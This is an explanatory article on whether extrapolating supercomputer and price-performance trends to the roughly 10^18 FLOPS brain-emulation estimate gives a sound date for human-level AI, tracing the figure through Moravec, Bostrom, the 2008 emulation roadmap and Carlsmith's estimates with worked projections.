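# Extrapolating supercomputer trends to 10^18 FLOPS: when the projected date is a reasonable basis for AI timelines

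## What is a 10^18 FLOPS computer, and why was it linked to human-level AI?

A 10^18 FLOPS computer, or exaflop machine, performs a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. Five supercomputers on the main public ranking now reach this speed at the precision scientists normally use, and their owners run physics, climate and other simulations on them. The figure was linked to human-level AI because it is one of several published estimates of the computing power needed to model the human brain. Since the 1980s, forecasters have reasoned that human-level AI, roughly a system that can do the intellectual work a person can, should become possible at about the time computers reach such an estimate. The resulting dates are used in AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

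The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the argument its best-known early form in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a more academic version. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument part of a larger story about technology in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the 10^18 figure for a fairly simple model of every neuron and synapse. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that is built from a scan of one particular brain and reproduces how that brain works.

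### Operations, speed and precision

A computer stores a floating-point number in a form of scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent that places the point, so the same format can hold the mass of an electron and the mass of the Sun. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPS, with a final S for "per second", is the rate at which a computer performs these operations.

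FLOPS measures the rate of computation and FLOP measures the total amount, like a car's speed and the distance it has covered. An exaflop machine running at full speed for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and a machine a thousand times slower does the same work in a little under three years. Estimates of the brain's computation are rates because a brain has to keep up with the world around it. AI developers usually describe the computation used to train a model as a total, since training can run for as long as they are willing to wait.

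If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second without stopping, they would need about four years to do what an exaflop machine does in one second.

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. With 64 bits it keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, and with 16 bits only about three. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits because rounding errors accumulate over billions of steps. AI models can use much less precise numbers, and chip makers take advantage of this because the same area of silicon can do many more operations per second at lower precision. Two computers advertised as reaching an exaflop may therefore differ greatly in speed when compared at the same precision.

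### What the TOP500 list measures

The usual ranking of supercomputers is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest, published twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large set of dense linear equations at 64-bit precision. "Dense" means that nearly every unknown appears in nearly every equation, which keeps the processors busy with arithmetic.

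At the top since June 2026 is LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists four different speeds for it.

| Measure | What it reflects | LineShine, exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | Arithmetic from the advertised clock rate; no program runs | 2.736 |
| HPL | Dense equations at 64-bit precision | 2.198 |
| HPL-MxP | A similar problem, mostly at lower precision, with a correction at the end | 7.92 |
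| HPCG | Sparse equations, where much of the time goes on fetching data | 0.022 |

The fastest machine on the list runs at two exaflops, nearly eight, or about 0.02, depending on how its speed is measured. The highest figure is 360 times the lowest, so a forecast of "10^18 FLOPS" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure. Sandberg and Bostrom compare their estimate with the TOP500 trend, which in practice means HPL. But they also name communication between processors as a major bottleneck in large neural simulations, which is a reason to suspect that an HPL score overstates how useful a machine would be for running a brain model.

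The list also leaves out a lot of computing because owners choose whether to submit a score, and the companies that buy most of the new AI hardware generally don't. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), only 27 systems were new to the list in November 2026, the fewest ever. The same article puts the largest known AI data centers at the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

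### Three trends that people call Moore's law

Forecasters who extend "Moore's law" into the future may have any of three quantities in mind.

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors per chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. Two other measures are price-performance, which is the number of FLOPS a dollar of hardware buys, and top performance, which is the speed of the fastest machine, whatever it costs.

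For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because the three rose together. "It is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says," Bostrom wrote in 1998, and he proposed keeping the name but applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Kurzweil made the same choice, pointing out that transistor counts cover only one technology and miss improvements in computer design, such as having many processors work in parallel. His chart of speed per dollar starts with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. By this reasoning, if growth continued through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, it may also continue after transistors stop shrinking. The argument is only inductive. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) called Moore's law "merely an observed regularity" that could stop holding at any time.

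The performance of the top supercomputers can grow faster than transistors per chip or FLOPS per dollar. Doubling the number of chips in a supercomputer roughly doubles its performance, with some losses in communication. Transistors per chip stay the same, and so does the number of FLOPS per dollar, because the cost doubles too. A government or company in a hurry can therefore buy a machine with a given performance years before the trend would predict, but this doesn't make the chips cheaper.

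### Doubling time and decade time

All three quantities have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. People usually state the pace as a doubling time. For gaps of many powers of ten it is handier to use the decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. (The "decade" here is a factor of ten and has nothing to do with ten years.) If a quantity starts at N₀, doubles every d years and grows tenfold every D years, then after t years it stands at

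N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d) = N₀ × 10^(t/D)

A tenfold increase takes about 3.32 doublings, so the decade time D (the time for a tenfold increase) is related to the doubling time d by D = 3.32 × d. If the doubling time is 18 months, a tenfold increase takes almost exactly five years and a thousandfold increase takes about fifteen.

Moore's two-year doubling amounts to a tenfold increase every 6.6 years. Sandberg and Bostrom measured the other two trends as they stood in 2008. Top performance on the TOP500 grew tenfold every 3.7 years, and they suspected this was because the number of processors per machine was also growing exponentially. Price-performance grew more slowly, taking 5.6 years to increase tenfold when measured in simple instructions per dollar and 7.7 years when measured in Linpack performance per dollar. Over twenty years, growing tenfold every 3.7 years gives an increase of about 250,000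 times, while growing tenfold every 7.7 years gives an increase of about 400 times.

Exponential growth also explains much of the argument's appeal. If someone underestimates the computing power needed to match the brain by a factor of ten, the projected date slips only by the time computers take to become ten times faster. That is perhaps four to eight years, which is tolerable in a forecast spanning several decades. Kurzweil, Bostrom and the 2008 roadmap all use this point to defend rough brain estimates. The point is correct, but it doesn't apply to errors in the growth rate, whose effect builds up with every year of the projection.

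### The argument in three links

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows.

1. A human brain, or a system that does what a brain does, needs X FLOPS.
2. Computers reach X FLOPS at a given price in year Y.
3. Human-level AI, or a brain emulation, comes in year Y or soon after.

One reason to expect the third step to follow is that the brain already produces human intelligence with some arrangement of roughly that much computing. Another is that it would explain why early AI failed. On this view, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s were trying to get intelligence out of machines with the processing power of an insect, and Bostrom thought it easy to see in retrospect that they could not have succeeded.

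Forecasters also focused on hardware for convenience, because it was the only input with forty years of data from which to project a date. Bostrom conceded in 2000 that software progress is harder to quantify, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that for AI there was no clear metric of the distance left to go.

Any one of the three links can fail while the other two hold. The brain estimate may be too high or too low, most obviously because nobody knows how much biological detail a model has to include. If a cleverly designed system needs far less computing than a brain model, human-level AI could arrive well before Y.

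On the second link, the trend may slow down, but the choice of price can make the projected date just as wrong. Moravec judged in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain. He did not think this mattered much, because no one would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people are available. He asked instead when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough, which puts Y decades later on the same brain estimate. Bostrom used the best supercomputers and added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to comparable machines. The roadmap's two dates for 10^18 FLOPS, 2019 and 2042, both assume a budget of $1 million and differ only in the trend.

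The third link covers everything other than hardware. In 2000, Bostrom listed the requirements as hardware, software and input/output devices such as cameras and robot arms, and considered only the last already solved. For an emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom require a way to scan a brain in fine detail and a way to turn the scan into a working model. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient". All of them thought human-level AI needed more than a fast computer, though critics sometimes write as if they didn't. They expected the rest to be ready in time, or not long after. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this assumption in a comment on Moravec's essay. He noted that many AI researchers had chosen problems where they believed the obstacle was how much their programs knew. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to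 follow processor speed.

### What a projected date can mean

People have used Y in three ways, and a year that is badly wrong in one use may be perfectly good in another.

Sandberg and Bostrom mostly use it as an earliest date. They describe the calculation as finding "the earliest point in time" at which there are enough resources for an emulation of a given kind at a given price. This omits the third link. The forecast fails only if someone emulates a brain before Y, so it should use the lowest credible value of X.

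Others treat Y as a central estimate, their single best guess of the date. Kurzweil comes closest. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the argument of his later book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In that argument, both the hardware and the software for human intelligence are in place by the end of the 2020s, and by 2029 a computer passes the Turing test, holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's. The weak point, as AI Impacts notes, is that Kurzweil says understanding of software is growing fast but never compares its pace with that of hardware or expresses it in years. Bostrom's 1998 paper outlines "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, which is easy to misread as the same kind of forecast. In a postscript ten years later, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and put the probability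 of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

Y can also serve as a warning that hardware is no longer the obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom consider which requirement for emulation might be met last. If it is computing power, researchers would emulate steadily more complex animals as machines improved, and society would see human emulation coming. If it is brain scanning or neural modelling, powerful enough computers would already exist, and a breakthrough could take the field from simple organisms to complex ones suddenly and on small budgets. Forecasters call this unused computing power a hardware overhang. The cautious choice for such a warning is the highest credible X, because the claim is that there is enough computing power even if emulating the brain takes a lot of it.

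These readings can be years apart, as Bostrom's own range shows. Assuming the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, he expected the best supercomputers to be fast enough between 2004 and 2008. Assuming 10^17, his upper estimate, he expected this between 2015 and 2024. Human-level AI first becomes conceivable at the early dates, on his assumptions. Once the late dates have passed, a shortage of computing is no longer a good explanation for its absence.

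## Where does the figure of 10^18 come from, and how firm is it?

The figure comes from one row of a table in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. For most of them they estimated the required compute by multiplying three numbers:

required compute = parts in the model × operations per update × updates per second

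A part is whatever the model keeps track of, such as a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The calculation assumes the model runs in real time, taking one second to compute one second of brain activity. Four of the levels matter most here.

| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | Printed total, FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
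| Spiking neural network | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments with 10 variables each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^16 compartments with 100 substances each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |

The population model divides the brain into 100 million groups of neurons and tracks only the average activity of each group. A spiking neural network models every neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the sum passes a threshold. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about ten thousand short compartments and calculates the voltage and ion flow in each, so one branch of a neuron can do some processing of its own. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in every compartment.

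So the figure of 10^18 FLOPS depends on one particular modelling choice. The next, more detailed level in the table requires ten thousand times as much computation, and the last, which follows single molecules, requires 10^43 FLOPS.

### A missing factor of ten

The spiking-network row gives a total of 10^18, but 10^15 synapses times 10 operations times 1,000 updates per second is 10^19. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith remarks that the 10^18 seems inconsistent with the method used in the rest of the table.

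The printed total follows if we assume either 10^14 synapses, which is within the range of published counts, or a single operation per synapse per update, which is enough for a very simple synapse. It isn't clear which of these Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind, if either.

A factor of ten used to shift the projected date by only a few years, but it now determines whether the target has already been reached. LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, runs HPL at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPS, which is more than twice the printed figure but less than a quarter of the product of the row's factors.

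The electrophysiology row has problems too. Its total is right only if each compartment counts as one part. If the ten variables are counted separately, as they seem to be in the row's entry of 10^16, the total would be 10^23. The row also multiplies 1,000 operations per millisecond of brain time by 10,000 updates per second, although a second has only 1,000 milliseconds. Taken literally, those units give 10^21.

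A similar slip produces a second 10^18 elsewhere in the roadmap. Its list of rival estimates includes an unattributed one for 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 compartments running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron's ion channels open and close. At 1,200 operations per compartment, the total is 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS. But the roadmap's own list of neuron models gives 1,200 as the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond. Simulating a full second takes a thousand times as many, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPS. A reader who sees both 10^18 figures might think that two independent calculations agree, but this second one contains a unit error and describes a far more detailed model.

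Sandberg and Bostrom did warn that their numbers were order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

### How much detail is enough?

The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007, where the organisers took an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus ranged from the spiking network to the metabolome, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS in the roadmap's printed totals. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models. Two others thought that the first emulations might have to include protein complexes, though later ones could use less detail.

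The figure of 10^18 is therefore at the bottom of the range the participants favoured. John Fiala, who had proposed the scale of levels, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least a spiking network, and that capturing all the computing neurons do would probably require the metabolome or something finer. Others thought an individual brain would require at least the electrophysiology level. The roadmap thanks only thirteen participants by name, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are presumably more likely than most neuroscientists to think it feasible.

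The poll rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level of detail, a simple summary can stand in for everything smaller. Computers have this property. A program that imitates an old games console has to get the bits right, but it can ignore the voltages in the console's circuits. If brains also have such a level, the compute needed to emulate one depends on where that level lies, which nobody knows. If they don't, none of the FLOPS figures in the table is enough for an emulation.

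Other researchers have also arrived at 10^18. Carlsmith cites Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOPS. He also cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram, whom a 2012 article credited with the same figure. Although Markram's number matches the roadmap's, his was for a very detailed simulation, a kind that the roadmap estimates would take at least 10^22 FLOPS, or ten thousand times as much.

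### Counting spikes

Most other estimates also start from synapses, but they count the signals passing through them. In 1998, Bostrom took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, assumed that each synapse passes on 100 signals per second, and counted each signal as 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He counted each bit as one operation, a convention that has no particular justification in neuroscience.

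Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often fire together and carry redundant information. He also considered that the exact timing of inputs can determine whether a neuron fires, and that tracking it at a resolution of one millisecond would raise the estimate tenfold. He kept his original estimate because the other figures he had used seemed too high rather than too low.

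He was probably right about the firing rate. Spikes use a lot of energy, which limits how often neurons can fire. Carlsmith cites a 2003 analysis by Lennie, which estimated that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1. Replacing 100 with 1 in the 1998 calculation lowers the result from 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^15.

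AI Impacts used a similar count to measure something else, the brain's ability to move information around. The usual test of this in supercomputers is to search a huge random network and count the connections the machine follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). A brain can't run the test, but a spike crossing a synapse is at least roughly comparable to following one connection. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

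To turn this into FLOPS, AI Impacts (2015) looked at a small number of computers and found that they managed around 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. If brains had the same ratio, a brain would perform 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS. (The rounded ratio gives slightly more.)

There is no obvious reason why brains should have the same ratio, and the group says it hasn't investigated the matter. Supercomputer designers have improved arithmetic much faster than communication, so the ratio reflects the history of chips. The result is more useful as an estimate about machines. A conventional supercomputer that could pass messages as fast as a brain would probably be rated at 10^16 to a few times 10^17 FLOPS. Even this estimate assumes that following a connection conveys as much information as a spike does, and it ignores any communication inside neurons.

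Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of this type. He consulted more than 30 experts and built up the total in steps:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, make 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.
- Each of these costs 1 to 100 FLOP.
- The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS.

The low figure of 1 FLOP is for a model in which a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, for which one published estimate is 40 FLOP, and for things he might have missed. Very little precision seems necessary. Most estimates of the information held in a synapse's strength are under 5 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. His range is therefore better compared with the low-precision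 speeds of AI chips than with HPL scores.

The figure could still be too low if individual neurons do more computation than simple models assume. If a neuron's firing follows a rule as simple as the ones in common spiking models, computing it every millisecond for 10^11 neurons takes about 10^15 FLOPS. With one set of Hodgkin–Huxley equations per neuron, it takes about 10^17. But Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2020 that reproducing the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron took a seven-layer artificial neural network. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network for every neuron would take around 10^21 FLOPS. He thinks even Hodgkin–Huxley is overkill, partly because simpler models already predict real neurons' spikes fairly well. Some of the experts he interviewed disagreed, and many of the experiments behind those predictions injected current straight into the cell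 body, bypassing the branches where the extra complexity would be.

### Why the same network can cost 10^16 or 10^19

Much of the gap between Carlsmith's range and the roadmap's figure for a spiking network comes from different ways of counting computation rather than from disagreement about biology.

The roadmap's table includes the computation needed to update every synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one spike per second, 999 of those updates have no spike to transmit. An event-driven simulation avoids them by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives.

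Sandberg and Bostrom themselves give a cheaper formula in their chapter on neural simulation, taken from work by Brette and colleagues. It charges for updating the neurons at every time step, but for synapses only when spikes cross them:

cost per second = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a time step in seconds, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron once takes c_U operations, and passing a spike through one synapse takes c_P. With 10^11 neurons, time steps of a millisecond, one spike per second per neuron, 10^4 synapses per neuron, and c_U and c_P both equal to 10, updating the neurons requires 10^15 FLOPS and passing spikes through the synapses requires 10^16. The total is 1.1 × 10^16 FLOPS, about a thousandth of the 10^19 given by the table's factors for a network of the same size.

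The saving shrinks if the program has to compute the processes behind learning at a synapse between spikes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that keeping track of events also takes compute, which can cancel the gain in dense networks where neurons fire often, and that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to treat this way because their variables change continuously. They still find that handling synapses by events lowers the required compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for every species they looked at.

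### Starting from what the brain does

All the estimates so far are based on the brain's parts. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) instead began with a job that part of the brain does and asked how much computation a computer would need to do it.

Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is comparatively well understood. Like robot vision programs, it detects edges and movement in an image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying the signal for one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he arrived at 100 million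 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The weakest step is the scaling factor of 100,000, which is a ratio of volumes. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, and scaling by that ratio would give only 10^12. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did a similar calculation in 1989 and reported a range from 10^12 to 10^14. The estimate is also in instructions per second rather than FLOPS, and the ratio between the two varied by a factor of at least a hundred across computers in the historical data that Sandberg and Bostrom examined.

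Robot vision programs may also have been doing much less than a retina does. Carlsmith reports that some recent neural networks trained to predict the output of retinal cells need at least 10^7 FLOPS per cell. For a million output cells, with no sharing of work between them, that would be 10^13 FLOPS for the retina, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 10^18 FLOPS for the brain. This is weak support for 10^18, since nobody designed those networks to use little computation and Carlsmith gives them little weight, but it shows how much the estimate can change when a single input is replaced.

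Moravec's number allows 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he said was probably not enough to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without representing any of them individually.

The researcher Eric Drexler later made similar comparisons with AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate. AI Impacts' summary is that these comparisons suggest the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOPS. They depend on knowing what share of the brain does each task, and on the rest of the brain being no harder to replace.

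### What Carlsmith concludes, and what he doesn't

Carlsmith used four methods. He gives most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, as in the spike calculation, and less to scaling up from a known function. His third method uses physics to set an upper bound. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on about 20 watts can't perform more than roughly 10^22 irreversible operations per second. He thinks the required compute is unlikely to exceed this bound, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He discusses the fourth method, which starts from communication as AI Impacts did, only briefly and has not vetted it.

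He concludes that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

He acknowledges that these are one person's judgments. He is a philosopher by training, he found no consensus among neuroscientists, and he thinks the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also gives a reason to doubt that more data alone will settle the matter. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything. They found interesting structure in the data, but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

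The figure of 10^15 is not a minimum either. Carlsmith compares his project to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old bridge across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. The estimate also assumes that memory and communication are sufficient. It doesn't address how hard it would be to create the software, including the training, which for a modern AI system takes far more computing than running it once. Carlsmith writes that even if his best guesses are right, it doesn't follow that AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon.

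### Two questions behind the numbers

The low and high estimates mostly measure different things: the computing needed to reproduce a brain's mechanism and the computing needed to perform the tasks a brain performs.

Sandberg and Bostrom were asking about the mechanism, since an emulation has to work like the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

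Moravec and Carlsmith asked how much computation it takes to match the brain's performance on tasks. Carlsmith studies the brain's mechanism only as evidence for this, so he can leave out any detail that doesn't affect performance. An emulation of a particular person may need details that a system could lack and still perform the same tasks.

Forecasts of AI should be based on performance, so they can use the roadmap's figures only as upper limits. A low task-based figure is almost useless for forecasting emulation.

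The date depends on how much computing the first working system needs, and as Bostrom noted in 1998, that system is unlikely to be the most efficient one. This pushes the relevant estimate back up. The retina estimate assumes that a short program can replace a thousand neurons, but writing that program requires understanding what those neurons do. If researchers can learn that only by first building a whole artificial brain, the shortcut will come too late to help produce human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected that early emulations might need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out.

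### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work hasn't narrowed the range. Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the roadmap's figures and called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because, as in 2008, nobody knows which biological details are necessary. They worked out two scenarios at 16-bit precision. The less demanding one has very simple spiking neurons. The other has five compartments per neuron, Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. They expect a simulation of a human brain updated at fixed time steps to need a large AI cluster, but not more than the biggest ones can supply. Their example is xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s have a theoretical speed of over 10^20 FLOPS at 16 bits. Neither scenario is an upper limit, because both omit the long-term changes in synapses that store memories, so the resulting model could not learn anything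 lasting.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a 2025 paper on brain-like computer design, puts the human brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOPS, a range that includes the old figure of 10^18. A second estimate in the paper, based on storage capacity, is 6.24 × 10^18. The range corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each performing 1,000 to 10,000 operations 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. That rate is the fastest at which a neuron could fire, given the short pause it needs after each spike. Real neurons average about a thousandth of that rate or less, so the range describes a brain with every neuron firing at its maximum rate, which no brain could sustain.

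Others have adjusted an existing estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that brains are highly efficient. This gives 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOPS, give or take two orders of magnitude. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, give or take one order of magnitude, and treats it as a convenient unit of measurement rather than a claim that such a computer would reproduce a mind. These numbers are close partly because they draw on the same literature, so their agreement adds little evidence.

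### What the spread means in years

Because an extra order of magnitude adds only about five years to the projected date, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, "exact numbers are not necessary". The claim is easy to test. With a decade time of D years, raising the required compute from X₁ to X₂ delays the date by

delay = D × log₁₀(X₂ / X₁)

For D they used 3.7 years for supercomputers and, in effect, 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

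| Source of uncertainty | Orders of magnitude | Delay at 3.7 years | Delay at 6.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network: printed total or its own factors (10^18 or 10^19) | 1 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Carlsmith's best guess or the roadmap's spiking network (10^15 or 10^18) | 3 | 11 years | 19 years |
| Carlsmith's range for the brain's mechanisms (10^13 to 10^17) | 4 | 15 years | 26 years |
| Levels favoured at the workshop (10^18 to 10^25) | 7 | 26 years | 45 years |
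| Published estimates collected by AI Impacts (10^12 to 10^28) | 16 | 59 years | 102 years |

Five years per order of magnitude is a fair average of the two rates, and the remark holds up well for errors in the synapse count or uncertainty about the firing rate. It fails for the choice of level, which is the most important uncertainty. The workshop's range alone spans 26 to 45 years, longer than the wait that the roadmap's supercomputer trend implied for a spiking network.

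The fastest machine on the TOP500 can already reach about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS, even at 64 bits, so the choice between estimates of 10^14 and 10^18 no longer affects the wait for the fastest hardware. Higher estimates still affect it. If an emulation needs the roadmap's 10^22 FLOPS, top performance has to grow more than four-thousandfold, which would take about 14 years even at the pace of 2008.

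## How is a date calculated from the trend?

Once a forecaster has chosen a figure for required compute, three more numbers give a date. They are the compute available at the start, the year of that start, and the decade time:

year = start year + decade time × log₁₀(required compute / compute available at the start)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases still needed. Going from 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 to 10^18 takes three, so at four years each the projected date is 2020. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of dating brain emulation by when the growth curve meets the requirement.

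The starting compute can be the speed of a particular machine or FLOPS per dollar multiplied by a budget. Appendix B of the 2008 roadmap uses both. Its formulas give four dates between 2019 and 2042 for reaching the 10^18 FLOPS of a spiking neural network. Sandberg and Bostrom printed only the earliest and latest in their main table, and the budget in the heading above the earliest date doesn't match the calculation.

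### The data and the growth rates

For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a long table that lists machines by year, manufacturer and model, with several measures of speed for each. They divided speed in MIPS (million instructions per second) by price in 2007 dollars and fitted an exponential curve. The curve gives about 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007 and rises tenfold every 5.6 years. If their version of the table also stopped in 2003, the 2007 value is itself a short extrapolation.

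Brain estimates are in FLOPS, so the MIPS trend has to be converted. Among machines with both measures, FLOPS grew a little more slowly than MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89. The final formula uses 0.88. With that exponent, FLOPS per dollar grow only 7.6 times in the 5.6 years that MIPS per dollar take to grow tenfold, so a tenfold increase in FLOPS per dollar takes 5.6 / 0.88 = 6.4 years.

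They compared this with two other data sets. The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to the 1800s. His series is nearly flat until about 1940, when electronic computers arrived, and then improves tenfold every 5.6 years. In Kurzweil's data, a tenfold improvement takes 6.7 years.

For supercomputers, the roadmap used the TOP500 lists from 1993 to 2008, in which speed grew tenfold every 3.7 years. An earlier analysis by Dror Feitelson, covering 1993 to 2003, had found a doubling time of 13.5 months. The roadmap converts this to a tenfold increase every 3.82 years, but the correct figure is 3.74, which is closer to its own result. The appendix also gives a formula for the slowest machine on the list, in which speed grows tenfold every 3.92 years, but doesn't show the fit behind it.

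The TOP500 data show that supercomputer speed grows tenfold every 3.7 years. The roadmap's main text applies this figure to price-performance, although the data contain no prices, as the appendix acknowledges. Using the same number for FLOPS per dollar assumes that a top machine costs the same every year.

### Four dates for the same target

| Starting point | FLOPS at the start | Tenfold increases needed | Decade time, years | Date |
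|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 1.03 × 10^15 in 2008 | 2.99 | 3.7 | 2019 |
| Supercomputer hardware for $1 million | 1.03 × 10^13 in 2008 | 4.99 | 3.7 | 2026–27 |
| 500th machine on the TOP500 | 9.0 × 10^12 in 2008 | 5.05 | 3.92 | about 2028 |
| Ordinary computers for $1 million | 2.33 × 10^12 in 2007 | 5.63 | 6.4 | 2042 |

**The fastest machine.** When the roadmap came out, the fastest computer in the world was Roadrunner, which IBM had built for the Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) gives its HPL speed as 1.026 petaflops, or 1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS, the first score above a petaflop. OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* specifies that this was sustained speed in double precision, which means 64 bits. The calculation is

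2008 + 3.7 × log₁₀(10^18 / (1.026 × 10^15)) = 2008 + 3.7 × 2.99 = 2019.1

A footnote in the roadmap gives Roadrunner's speed as 1.7 petaflops instead. According to HandWiki's *Roadrunner (Supercomputer)* (2022), the machine was designed for that peak speed. Starting from 1.7 petaflops would have given 2018, so the roadmap's date of 2019 must be based on the measured speed.

The choice of starting machine has little effect on the projected date. BlueGene/L, which Roadrunner had just pushed into second place, ran at 478 teraflops (4.78 × 10^14 FLOPS). Starting from there would have moved the date to 2020.

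**Supercomputer hardware for $1 million.** To estimate a price, Sandberg and Bostrom divided Roadrunner's speed by its cost of roughly $100 million. This gives 10.26 million FLOPS (MFLOPS) per dollar, and their formula is

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

where t is the year. A million dollars therefore buys 1.026 × 10^13 FLOPS in 2008, a hundredth of a Roadrunner, and reaches 10^18 in 2026.5.

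The price of Roadrunner is a little uncertain. *No Surprise* (Ferguson, 2008) also gives $100 million, but *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) reports around $130 million. Using the higher price delays the projected date by about five months, to the end of 2026.

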